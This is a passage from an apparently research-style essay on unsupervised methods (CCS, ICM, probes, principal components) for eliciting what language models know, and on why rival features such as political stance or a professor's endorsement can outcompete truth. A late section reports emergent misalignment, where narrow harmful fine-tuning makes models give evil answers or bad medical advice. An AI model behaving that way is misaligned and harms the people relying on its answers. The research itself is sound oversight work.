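The same thing happens in language models. *Cluster-norm* repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with distracting words at the end of film reviews. Sentiment was easy to read from the activations, but it wasn't the direction of greatest variance. A probe trained with labels identified sentiment with 94% accuracy, compared with 51% for the top principal component.

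### How well a probe recovers the concept

A second approach is to train a linear probe on the activations with correct labels and use its accuracy on new items as the score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggested this as one possible measure of salience. Their study, at OpenAI, used small models to label training data for much larger base models, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They compared several ways of training on a set of language tasks:

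| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model, correct labels | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on the small model's labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |

The ten-point gap between the first two rows suggests that the base model's final activations did not represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way. Fine-tuning on the small model's labels closed 60% of the gap, so the correct concept became easier to read even though many of those labels were wrong. The researchers probed only the last layer, and some of the tasks may have been more linear in earlier layers. Fine-tuning may also have made the small model's mistakes easier to read, in which case a rival concept gained salience too.

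Accuracy also doesn't show how much labelled data a probe needed. Probes for two concepts might both reach 95% accuracy, one after training on 20 labelled examples and the other after 20,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is lower when the activations encode the concept in a regular, easily learned form.

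Burns, Izmailov and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open problems.

### How training makes a latent feature salient

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a mathematical account of what happens when a large model learns from a small one. Their model describes each input as a list of d numbers, x, and the correct reward as a sum over K tasks:

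r*(x) = Σₖ rₖ(θₖ · x)

Each task depends on the input only through one direction, θₖ. Pretraining has narrowed the large model's search for θₖ to a smaller space of s dimensions, but has not identified θₖ within it. The large model is a two-layer network with a group of neurons for each task. At the start, the target task's neurons point in random directions within its space, so their typical alignment with that task's θₖ is only about 1/√s, where 1 is perfect alignment.

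The small model has approximately learned the target direction. The large model generates inputs that lie mostly in the target task's space, the small model scores them, and the large model trains on the transformed scores. Awano and Suzuki prove that after roughly s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed fraction of the target neurons point almost exactly along θ. The number of steps depends on s rather than the much larger d because pretraining has narrowed the search. Under certain conditions, the neurons for other tasks keep their directions.

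In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, suitable neurons that began with an alignment of at least 0.09 reached about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Neurons for a second task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own feature.

In the theory, "making a concept more salient" means turning neurons towards a direction that the model had only roughly located. The theory covers two-layer networks and synthetic data, requires the target task's reward function to be symmetric around zero, and doesn't analyse how the output layer learns. It also assumes that the small model has the right concept. The target θ is whatever the small model has learned, so if that were a popular misconception, the large model would, by the same proof, come to represent the misconception more strongly.

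### How well the labels predict one another

ICM's mutual predictability can also measure salience if a researcher labels the whole dataset according to h and averages the log probabilities, instead of searching for labels. Unlike the measures based on activations, it distinguishes a concept from its exact opposite. Swapping "True" and "False" throughout leaves the share of variance unchanged, and a probe only has to reverse its weights. But the swap does affect mutual predictability, because the model has learned what "True" usually means. Wen and colleagues give the example of two claims, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Labeling both claims true is more probable under the model than labeling both false, although either labeling is consistent.

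On TruthfulQA, CCS probes reached 63% accuracy and models fine-tuned on ICM's labels reached 91%. The correct answers may therefore be more prominent in the model's predictions than along the directions CCS finds. Some of the difference probably comes from fine-tuning itself, which changes the whole model, whereas CCS leaves the model unchanged.

### How few examples call the concept up

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put two concepts in direct competition. They gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fit both concepts equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the model on 1,200 disagreement items, such as positive restaurant reviews, and calculated for each concept

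h-accuracy = (number of items where the model's answer equals h(x)) / (number of items).

The two scores add up to 1, and 0.5 means no preference. Both models tested strongly preferred sentiment over a review's type, length or final punctuation mark. In a set of online comments, neither model clearly preferred toxicity over features such as the religion or gender mentioned.

This procedure ranks two concepts but doesn't give either a score of its own. For that, we can use the prequential description length, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use to study how fine-tuning brings out abilities:

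L = −Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples. The lower the probability the model gives a label, the more bits that label takes. If a model needs two examples to identify the concept, 100 yes-or-no labels take about 2 bits in total. A hundred random labels take about 100 bits, because the model never learns to predict them.

A single example can be enough if the model already has the concept. If the model is choosing among 16 possible rules and only one fits the example, that example removes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty about the rule, even though a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. The description length depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so two researchers could get different values for the same model and concept.

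Few-shot performance can differ from probe accuracy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found that five correctly labelled examples in the prompt made their largest models competitive with fine-tuned ones on many of the seven language tasks they tested. Their linear probes fell well short of fine-tuning. A short prompt can evidently elicit concepts that a linear probe of the last layer cannot fully recover.

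### What the poem test shows

These distinctions help explain why ICM failed to recover a private preference for poems that mention the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. But they did not measure the salience of "contains the word sun" separately, and on some measures it would probably be high. A linear probe should easily detect a common word, and a few labelled pairs might be enough for a large model to infer the rule. In a narrower sense, the concept was not salient, because the prompt gave no hint of it.

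So the test is good evidence that ICM can miss a concept that the prompt doesn't suggest, but not that ICM adopted a wrong one. Chance-level accuracy could mean that ICM labelled the poems by some other standard of quality, unrelated to the sun, or that its labels followed no concept at all. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to compare ICM's labels with a second answer key as well, such as critics' ratings of the poems.

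### Dependence on the dataset and the prompt

A concept can gain or lose salience without any change to the model. Suppose a feature moves the activations a distance c in one direction when it is present and the same distance in the other when it is absent. If it is present in a share p of the items, it contributes variance of

4p(1 − p)c².

In a list of political statements that is half left-wing and half right-wing, political leaning contributes c². If only 5% are left-wing, its contribution drops to 0.19c², and another feature may rank first. The "Banana/Shed" experiment changed the ranking in a similar way, by adding a feature that split the reviews in half.

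Prompts also affect which concepts are salient. Farquhar and colleagues ran unsupervised methods on TruthfulQA with three prompts. The default asked whether an answer was true or false. The second added instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths, and the third said that a Professor Smith had been given those instructions. With Chinchilla, accuracy was worst under the default prompt, especially for the top principal component and k-means. In plots of the three leading components, true and false answers did not form visible clusters under the default prompt, but they separated somewhat under the other two. The differences were less systematic in other models.

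Farquhar and colleagues call these details of the prompt irrelevant because they should not affect what the model knows. That seems right about knowledge, but a warning about myths could easily affect how prominent the truth is. A developer could take advantage of this by choosing the prompt that works best, but it is hard to find out which one does without labels.

Salience also varies between models. Si and colleagues showed two versions of GPT-3 a set of examples that could be about either logical entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) or genre (government documents or fiction). On items where the two disagreed, the base model followed genre 88% of the time, compared with 29% for the instruction-tuned version.

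### Truth, frequency, simplicity and human attention

Salience describes how a particular model represents a concept, whereas the truth of a claim doesn't depend on any model. Both truth and a misconception can be salient, so we can't infer from a concept's salience whether its labels are correct.

Frequency in the training text affects salience but does not determine it. Lampinen and colleagues found that making a feature more common in the training data could increase its share of variance. But in their experiment with the easy and hard features, the shares still differed greatly even though every training example had a label for both. How often a claim is mentioned is also a poor measure of how many people believe it, since a myth can appear often because people keep debunking it.

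*Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two labels, the number of parameters a network needs, and how well a linear probe can read the feature before training. By most of these definitions, checking whether a review ends in an exclamation mark is much simpler than judging its sentiment. GPT-3 nevertheless relied more on sentiment. It had presumably already learned to extract sentiment from text during pretraining, so it could use sentiment as easily as a punctuation mark.

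People also cannot judge what is salient to a model by what stands out to them. On the blogger task, ICM picked out the male author far more accurately than human annotators did, so the model used cues that were not obvious to readers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a dataset may contain features that are more salient to the model than truth and that humans cannot detect. A developer searching the data for possible distractions would miss these features.

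### The circularity objection

Explaining a method's result by the salience of the concept it returned is circular if the result is the only evidence of that salience. Some of the research comes close to this. Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to maths problems and found that a character's endorsement of a solution reduced accuracy more than extra punctuation or a change of tense. They hypothesised that the endorsement was more salient to the model. This is plausible, but the drop in accuracy that suggested the hypothesis can't also confirm it. Farquhar and colleagues at one point describe the most prominent feature as the one "favoured by inductive biases", which makes it the most likely result by definition. Their plots of the leading components are better evidence, because a researcher can compare them with what CCS finds. The plots don't provide independent evidence for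 the top principal component method, because that method also selects by variance.

An independent measure of salience must therefore differ from the method's own criterion. For example, variance could predict the results of ICM, and the number of examples needed to call up a concept could predict those of CCS. Mutual predictability is not much use for predicting ICM's results, because ICM searches for labels that maximise it.

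Researchers have made this kind of prediction for supervised training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when two features both predict the label, training favours the one that is easier to read from the untrained network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a related result by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easy it was to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calculates how much data it should take for a network to switch from one feature to another and compares this with what trained networks do. Si and colleagues caution that Lovering's measure doesn't extend straightforwardly to examples in a prompt.

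For unsupervised elicitation, researchers would need to score the salience of truth and each rival concept on the same model, dataset and prompt, and record which concept they expect the method to return before running it. They would also need to include enough claims on which the concepts disagree. If truth and popular belief agree on 950 of 1,000 claims, and each marks half the claims as true, their correlation is 0.9. Popular belief would then appear to explain 0.9² = 81% as much of the variance in the activations as truth does, even if the activations represent only truth.

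Using only questions where popular belief is wrong would make this worse, because on yes-or-no questions popular belief is then the exact opposite of truth, and a probe that recovers one also recovers the other with its answers reversed. Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem by making their features statistically independent. The equivalent here is a dataset with equal numbers of true claims that people believe, true claims they reject, false claims they believe and false claims they reject.

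Building such a dataset requires correct labels, so researchers can't build one for the questions that motivate unsupervised elicitation, where correct labels aren't available. They also have to think of the rival concepts in advance. If a method returned a concept that nobody had listed, the method's labels might match none of the answer keys, and the researchers would learn only that their prediction had failed.

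## Why networks prefer easy features

When several features fit the training labels, a neural network often relies on the simplest one. This simplicity bias can help a network generalise, but it can also lead the network to learn a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but is not the intended concept, so it fails on data where the two no longer match. Most of the evidence comes from networks that learned from labels, often from scratch. If the same bias applies when researchers extract concepts from a pretrained model, they could estimate in advance which concept an unsupervised method will return.

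### Shortcuts and ordinary test sets

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard three-layer network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

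The training pictures don't indicate that people had shape in mind, and an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the mistake because it comes from the same source and contains the same coincidence. Only disagreement items, such as a star in the top left, can show which rule the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar failure in a system that detected pneumonia from X-rays. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They add that larger datasets usually still contain many opportunities for such shortcuts.

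### How strong the bias can be

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needs one piece. In a harder feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces. One dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own.

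To find out which features trained networks used, the researchers scrambled a feature by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Scrambling all 49 other features didn't change the networks' predictions or confidence. The networks could learn the harder features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

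Networks relied more on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. *What shapes feature representations?* reports a similar result with strings of 32 zeros and ones. The label depended on an easy linear feature and a hard one that required comparing inputs.

| Experiment | Easy feature | Hard feature | What the network relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, synthetic points | One linear feature, 100% predictive | 49 five-band features, each 100% predictive | The linear feature only |
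| Shah and colleagues, noisy version | One linear feature, 95% predictive | Many seven-band features, each 100% predictive | The linear feature only, with about 95% test accuracy |
| Shah and colleagues, joined images | A handwritten 0 or 1 | A car or truck (95.4% accuracy when used alone) | The digit only |
| *What shapes feature representations?*, binary strings | Linear, 80% predictive | Nonlinear, 90% predictive | Mainly the linear feature |
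| *What shapes feature representations?*, coloured shapes | Colour, 100% predictive | Shape, 100% predictive | Colour was easier to read from the trained network |

An ensemble of separately trained networks still ignored the harder features. Running a method from many random starting points may therefore give the same wrong answer each time.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, one linear and one with three bands. After a few steps of training, the weights on the linear input are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band input. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a two-layer network meant to learn a feature that depends on whether two inputs differ. A linear shortcut competes with this feature during training and eventually suppresses it if the shortcut's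 correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

These cases are deliberately clean. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) points out that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Real data rarely contain a feature that is trivial to extract and predicts the label nearly perfectly, so we shouldn't expect networks to ignore everything else as completely as they did here.

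### Predictivity and feature availability

Two properties affect which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input.

The binary strings show how they can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the easy feature is right 80% of the time, the hard one 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 examples, they disagree on 26:

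| | Hard feature right | Hard feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy feature right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Easy feature wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The hard feature is right on 18 of the 26 items where the two features disagree, so a network trained only for accuracy should follow it and score 90 out of 100. Following the easy feature gives a score of 80. The trained network still relied more on the easy feature because it was more available. The same kind of network did use the hard feature when the easy one carried little information, which shows that it could learn the hard feature.

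Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two properties separately. Their inputs are lists of 100 numbers that combine a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s:

x = α_c w_c z_c + α_s w_s z_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions, and each α controls how large its feature is in the input. The label y is +1 or −1, and a feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that z has the same sign as y. Each z follows a bell curve centred on yμ, where

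μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1).

A core feature that is 90% predictive has μ_c = 1.282, and a shortcut that is 85% predictive has μ_s = 1.036. With the correlation used in the experiments, the best possible rule gives z_c about 2.5 times as much weight as z_s. Making the shortcut 64 times larger in the input adds no information, since a network could divide by 64. But the trained networks relied on the shortcut more than the best rule does, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

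They found little such bias in linear networks. To explain this, they analysed a very wide two-layer network with the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation to how wide networks learn. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features' scales, but a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger αμ. In our example, the ReLU network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large as the core feature. The theorem doesn't determine how much this matters, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the ratio may need to be much larger to have a practical effect.

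The same pattern appears in photographs. In Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds against land or water backgrounds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. The networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, or removing patches of the background or its colour, improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted.

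Feature availability is hard to measure by itself on such data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability increases with its correlation with the true label. In Waterbirds, one shortcut can also hide another that the network learns later, so a low score for a rival concept would not rule that concept out.

### Easy features take up more variance

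In the experiments described so far, two features compete to predict one label. A pretrained model is more like a network trained to output both features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained such networks, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the networks' representations and the hard one for about 5%, even though both were learned equally well.

This matters for the top principal component method, which selects by variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a trained network's activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four components. Training networks on more easy features pushed the hard one into later and later components. A researcher looking only at the leading components could easily conclude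 that the network had never learned the hard feature.

The easy feature's variance kept increasing long after the network had learned it, most noticeably while the network was learning the hard feature. The order of learning and the multiple ways to compute a hard feature together accounted for nearly all of the gap.

The CCS loss may favour high-variance features, as explained earlier, and so may the way its probe learns. Since p = σ(θ · φ + b),

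∂p/∂θ = p(1 − p)φ.

Plain gradient descent changes each of a probe's weights in proportion to the activations along that weight's direction, and the probe then multiplies the weight by those activations again to compute its score. So a feature with ten times the variance has ten times the effect on the score after a step, other things being equal. Some optimisers rescale their steps, which would reduce this advantage. Contrast pairs can also remove it if the easy feature affects both halves equally.

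Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the imbalance influences later training. They trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both features, using labels that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers used the two features about equally when both predicted the labels weakly, but strongly favoured the easy one when both predicted them well. This experiment is closer to fitting a probe than the ones that trained networks from scratch, although the classifiers still had labels.

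The bias also has exceptions. Networks with residual connections, which carry information past some layers unchanged, favoured shape over colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour first. With moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser, the fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. In transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, the feature that explained the most variance depended on the layer. For strings of nested brackets, it was the depth of nesting at the end of the encoder and the type of the first bracket just before the output. An unsupervised method could also find different concepts in different layers of the same model.

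### What pretrained language models prefer

Pretraining can lead language models to favour meaning over punctuation, length and individual words, contrary to what the older vision results might suggest. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. The researchers fine-tuned them on 20 tasks where a linguistic feature and a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, fit the labels equally well. Even models with relatively little pretraining represented both kinds of feature, but RoBERTa began to favour the linguistic ones only after more than a billion words. This preference grew with more text and varied a good deal between pairs of features.

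A model can represent a concept long before it tends to use it. Feature preferences also varied by model and task in Si and colleagues' tests of two GPT-3 models. Both models preferred sentiment to punctuation. But on tasks that compare two pieces of text, the base model tended to prefer shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned model preferred the intended answer.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the intended feature. The figures below are averages on disagreement items and exclude the sentiment tasks, where the models already strongly favoured sentiment.

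| Change to the prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Meaningful label words instead of 0 and 1 | +11.9 points | +7.1 points |
| An instruction naming the feature | +1.6 points | +12.2 points |
| An explanation after each example | +14.4 points | +6.9 points |
| Examples that fit only the intended feature | +12.9 points | +9.4 points |

An instruction had almost no effect on the base model, the kind of model elicitation research often uses. These were 2022-era models and newer ones may respond better, but describing the intended concept may not be enough to select it.

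*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on tasks of varying complexity pick the simplest hypothesis that accounts for the examples in a prompt, even when a more flexible one would fit equally well. The tasks were synthetic and differed mainly in their number of dimensions. If the result extends to ordinary language models, a model given a prompt full of claims on which truth and popular belief agree would favour whichever of the two is simpler for it.

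Fine-tuning research suggests that the simpler concept may be quite abstract. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give stereotypically evil answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this effect. Both a narrow rule ("give bad medical advice") and a broader one ("behave badly") fit the data, and the narrow rule looks simpler to a person. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed produced models that gave bad medical advice without the wider change, by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains.

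Other researchers doubt how robust this preference is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. Preference models, which predict which of two responses people would choose, also rely too heavily on surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links this overreliance to artefacts in the training data.

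Pretraining has therefore changed which features are easy, and networks can now prefer an abstract concept. But they still take the older kind of shortcut, and no ranking of features seems to hold across tasks.

### Does the bias carry over to elicitation?

Unsupervised elicitation should be more vulnerable than supervised learning in one respect. With labels, a shortcut increases the loss whenever it gives the wrong answer, which creates some pressure towards the intended feature. CCS has no such pressure, because any consistent yes-or-no feature can achieve a minimal loss. In the binary-string example, the hard feature was ten points more predictive, but the network still relied more on the easy one. In CCS, the hard feature would have no such advantage, so how easily the probe can find each feature would matter more.

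The main argument against applying these findings to probes of pretrained models is that the networks in most of these studies had to learn the features. Checking whether four inputs have an odd sum is harder than reading one input, so training reaches the easy solution first. If a pretrained model represents both truth and popular belief, it has already learned those features. A probe only has to read them, and both may be equally easy to read even if one took far more text to learn.

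This is a good reason not to apply the results from untrained vision networks directly. It is a weaker defence of methods that depend on variance, because the networks with the 50% and 5% features had also learned both features perfectly. The finding that linear networks have little bias doesn't do much to defend these methods either, even though CCS uses a linear probe. In that finding, the labels determine how much weight each feature should get. The top principal component method is also linear, but it selects the feature with the most variance by design.

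ICM uses the model's predictions, not its activations. The experiments with ambiguous prompts are more relevant here because they, like ICM, ask a model to predict a label from other labelled examples. But Si and colleagues gave their models labels that fit two chosen concepts, while ICM starts with a few random labels and searches. If a model prefers one concept in a fixed prompt, ICM's search could plausibly arrive at that concept, but it might not.

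### Is truth or popular belief simpler?

There is a natural argument that truth should be easy for a network to learn. A question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so if people's mistakes are unrelated to one another, a model can predict the right answer from a general rule but has to memorise each mistake separately.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score compares the correct solution with every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

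share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct answer. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training.

When all the errors followed a single false rule for each type of problem, the preference disappeared. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% and moved closer to 50% after Krestnikov accounted for the length of the solutions. Results were similar for models with up to 3 billion parameters. In a test on Wikipedia text, where every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models also did not favour the true version.

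Popular misconceptions are more like the single false rule than like random errors, because millions of people make the same mistake. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. We might therefore expect models to prefer a myth if their training text repeats it more often than the truth.

But a simple rule about coherence doesn't explain all the results. In a further experiment, the truth won, with a score of 55.6%, against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Models didn't reject a false rule more strongly when it was made longer by storing 64 constants instead of one. It mattered more whether the model could predict which error would appear. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models, and real misconceptions, unlike a false rule of arithmetic,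 may conflict with a lot of other text.

Networks may favor popular belief over truth because popular belief directly helps predict what people write, whereas truth helps only to the extent that it affects the text. Many myths are also easy to state. For example, "People learn better in their preferred style" is a simple general rule, and the evidence against it takes longer to explain.

A model could learn popular belief as the facts plus a list of common mistakes, or learn the truth as popular belief plus a list of corrections. If the two disagree on 50 of 1,000 claims, either list takes about 280 bits to specify. One could argue that the list of mistakes makes popular belief the more complicated concept, but this holds only if the model already represents truth more simply, which is the point in dispute. A real model might compress either list by finding a pattern in the exceptions, such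 as a tendency for people to be too pessimistic about the world.

Truth and popular belief may also share most of their representation. The difference between them would then be a feature present in only 5% of the claims, so it would probably account for little of the variance. A method that seeks high variance might find the direction the two concepts share. Its answers on the other 50 claims would then depend on where the model places myths along that direction, regardless of which concept is simpler overall.

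## Tests in which a rival feature is more prominent than truth

The argument's second premise is that an unsupervised method returns the most salient of the concepts that fit its criterion. Testing this premise requires a dataset in which the intended concept and a rival are uncorrelated. "Banana/Shed" met that condition, but its rival was contrived. Canavan and colleagues built more natural datasets and tested more methods on them, including some that use labels from an easier task.

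### The methods compared

All the experiments on salient features used Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to judge each claim immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Prompting methods scored a claim by

score = log p("True") − log p("False"),

where p is the probability the model gives to each word as the next one. Probing methods used contrast pairs and measured how far apart the two halves lay along the probe's direction.

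| Method | What it relies on | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The question alone | None |
| Random few-shot prompt | Worked examples with random answers | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Worked examples with the model's own earlier answers | None |
| CCS and the top principal component | Unlabelled contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Statements that one number is larger than another | Easy task only |
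| Few-shot prompt with correct answers, supervised probe | Labelled examples of the task itself | Full |

The methods in the last row are ceilings, which show what the same model can do with correct labels. They help interpret a low score, which could mean either that the model lacks the information or that the method failed to extract it. ICM is not in the table because Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead, since it takes much less compute and Shrivastava and colleagues had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

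### A professor, extra punctuation and a change of tense

The first dataset gives one correct and one incorrect solution to each of many school maths problems. The model judges the claim that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. Canavan and colleagues picked one solution at random and made it stand out, using one kind of change per experiment.

| Planted feature | Change to the prompt | Accuracy of most methods |
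|---|---|---|
| A character's agreement | The person asking is unsure, and mentions that a professor gave the answer one solution reaches | Fell by over 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

These drops understate how often a method follows the professor, who is right half the time. Suppose a method has accuracy a on the original problems and now copies the professor on a share q of them. Its new accuracy is

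a′ = (1 − q)a + q/2.

If a is 80% (an invented figure), a 10-point drop means the method copies the professor's answer on a third of the problems. Its accuracy is then about 87% where the professor is right and 53% where the professor is wrong. A 5-point drop would correspond to copying on a sixth of the problems, and a 2-point drop to copying on a fifteenth.

On the other hand, a method that returned only the professor's opinion would score 50%. A drop of around 10 points looks more like a blend of two concepts than a replacement of one by the other, and the second premise as stated doesn't allow for blends.

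The researchers attribute the professor's larger effect to salience, but it could also arise because a professor's answer, unlike exclamation marks, is evidence about which solution is correct. A model trained on a lot of text in which professors get sums right could reasonably give the opinion some weight, especially when it can't work through the problem itself. Ease of extraction doesn't explain why the professor had the larger effect, since few features are easier to detect than a run of exclamation marks. The team knew which solution carried the planted feature in every problem, so they could have measured how much of the variance each feature explained instead of inferring salience from how much the feature hurt performance.

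They also tried Cluster-Norm, a method designed for this problem. It sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracts the average activations within each cluster, to try to remove whatever distinguishes the clusters. With the professor in the prompt, it did not noticeably improve the accuracy of either CCS or the top principal component. The clusters may have formed around some other property of the problems.

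### The same labels whichever concept the prompt requests

The other two datasets needed no planted feature. LIAR contains short political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other features. Canavan and colleagues ran each method twice on the same kind of data, changing only the concept named in the prompt. For example, one LIAR prompt claimed that the statement was politically left-wing, and the other claimed that it was factually correct.

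| Dataset | Concept requested | What the methods' labels matched | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political stance | Political stance, for every method | None |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political stance more than correctness | Ensembles of principal components |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more | Bootstrapped few-shot prompting |

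This is better evidence for the premise than the maths problems are. The methods succeeded when the prompt named one concept and failed when it named the other, as we should expect if one concept dominates. If the prompt had no effect and the methods picked a concept at random, they would have failed on political stance about as often as on correctness.

But the dominant concept may also be the only one the model can detect. A statement's political slant is often visible in its wording, whereas its accuracy may depend on a budget figure or a voting record that a small model never learned. If the activations don't separate true statements from false ones, a method such as CCS, which rewards confident answers, will favor some other division. The success of the principal-component ensembles suggests, though, that the activations contained at least some information about correctness. Toxicity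 and sexual explicitness pose a different problem because they overlap in meaning. Many readers would call a sexually explicit comment toxic, so labels that match both concepts are not clearly wrong.

The two exceptions came from different methods. Ensembles of principal components did not track political stance on LIAR but did track toxicity on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping did the reverse. A developer who chose either method because it succeeded on one of these datasets would have had a method that failed on the other.

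### Ensembles of unsupervised predictors

An ensemble combines the scores of many predictors, so even if the most salient concept is the wrong one, another predictor might track the intended concept. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components. Without labels, it is hard to decide how much weight to give each probe.

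One solution, called consensus weighting, adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 if it doesn't. This prevents probes that track the same concept with opposite signs from cancelling each other out.

With random probes, there is a reason to expect this rule to favour the most salient concept. Let w be the ensemble's current direction and Σ the covariance matrix of the differences between contrast-pair activations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random probe r agrees with the ensemble on most examples when r · Σw is positive, so after the sign correction the new probes point along Σw on average. Multiplying by Σ stretches a direction most along the top principal component, which is the direction of highest variance, so each added probe tends to pull the ensemble towards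 it. On LIAR, the random-probe ensembles followed political stance and only the principal-component ensembles didn't, which fits this account. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, which makes it harder for one concept to receive many votes.

The top component still has the largest scores in such an ensemble. Canavan and colleagues tried to remove that advantage by rescaling every probe's scores to the same variance, but this worsened performance on the maths problems with the professor, possibly because rescaling also amplifies components that carry mostly noise.

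### Labels from an easier task

The second remedy reintroduces some labels, but only for questions that people can answer reliably. The researcher trains the easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it unchanged to the hard task. Because these statements have no political stance, the probe can't learn to detect stance from them, and the researcher hopes it will learn to detect truth.

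Canavan and colleagues combined these labels with unsupervised methods in two ways. The first trains one probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one. A probe for political stance might have a low CCS loss on LIAR, but it should do badly on number comparisons. However, activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe could have a low loss on both tasks by reading truth along one direction for numbers and political stance along another for political statements.

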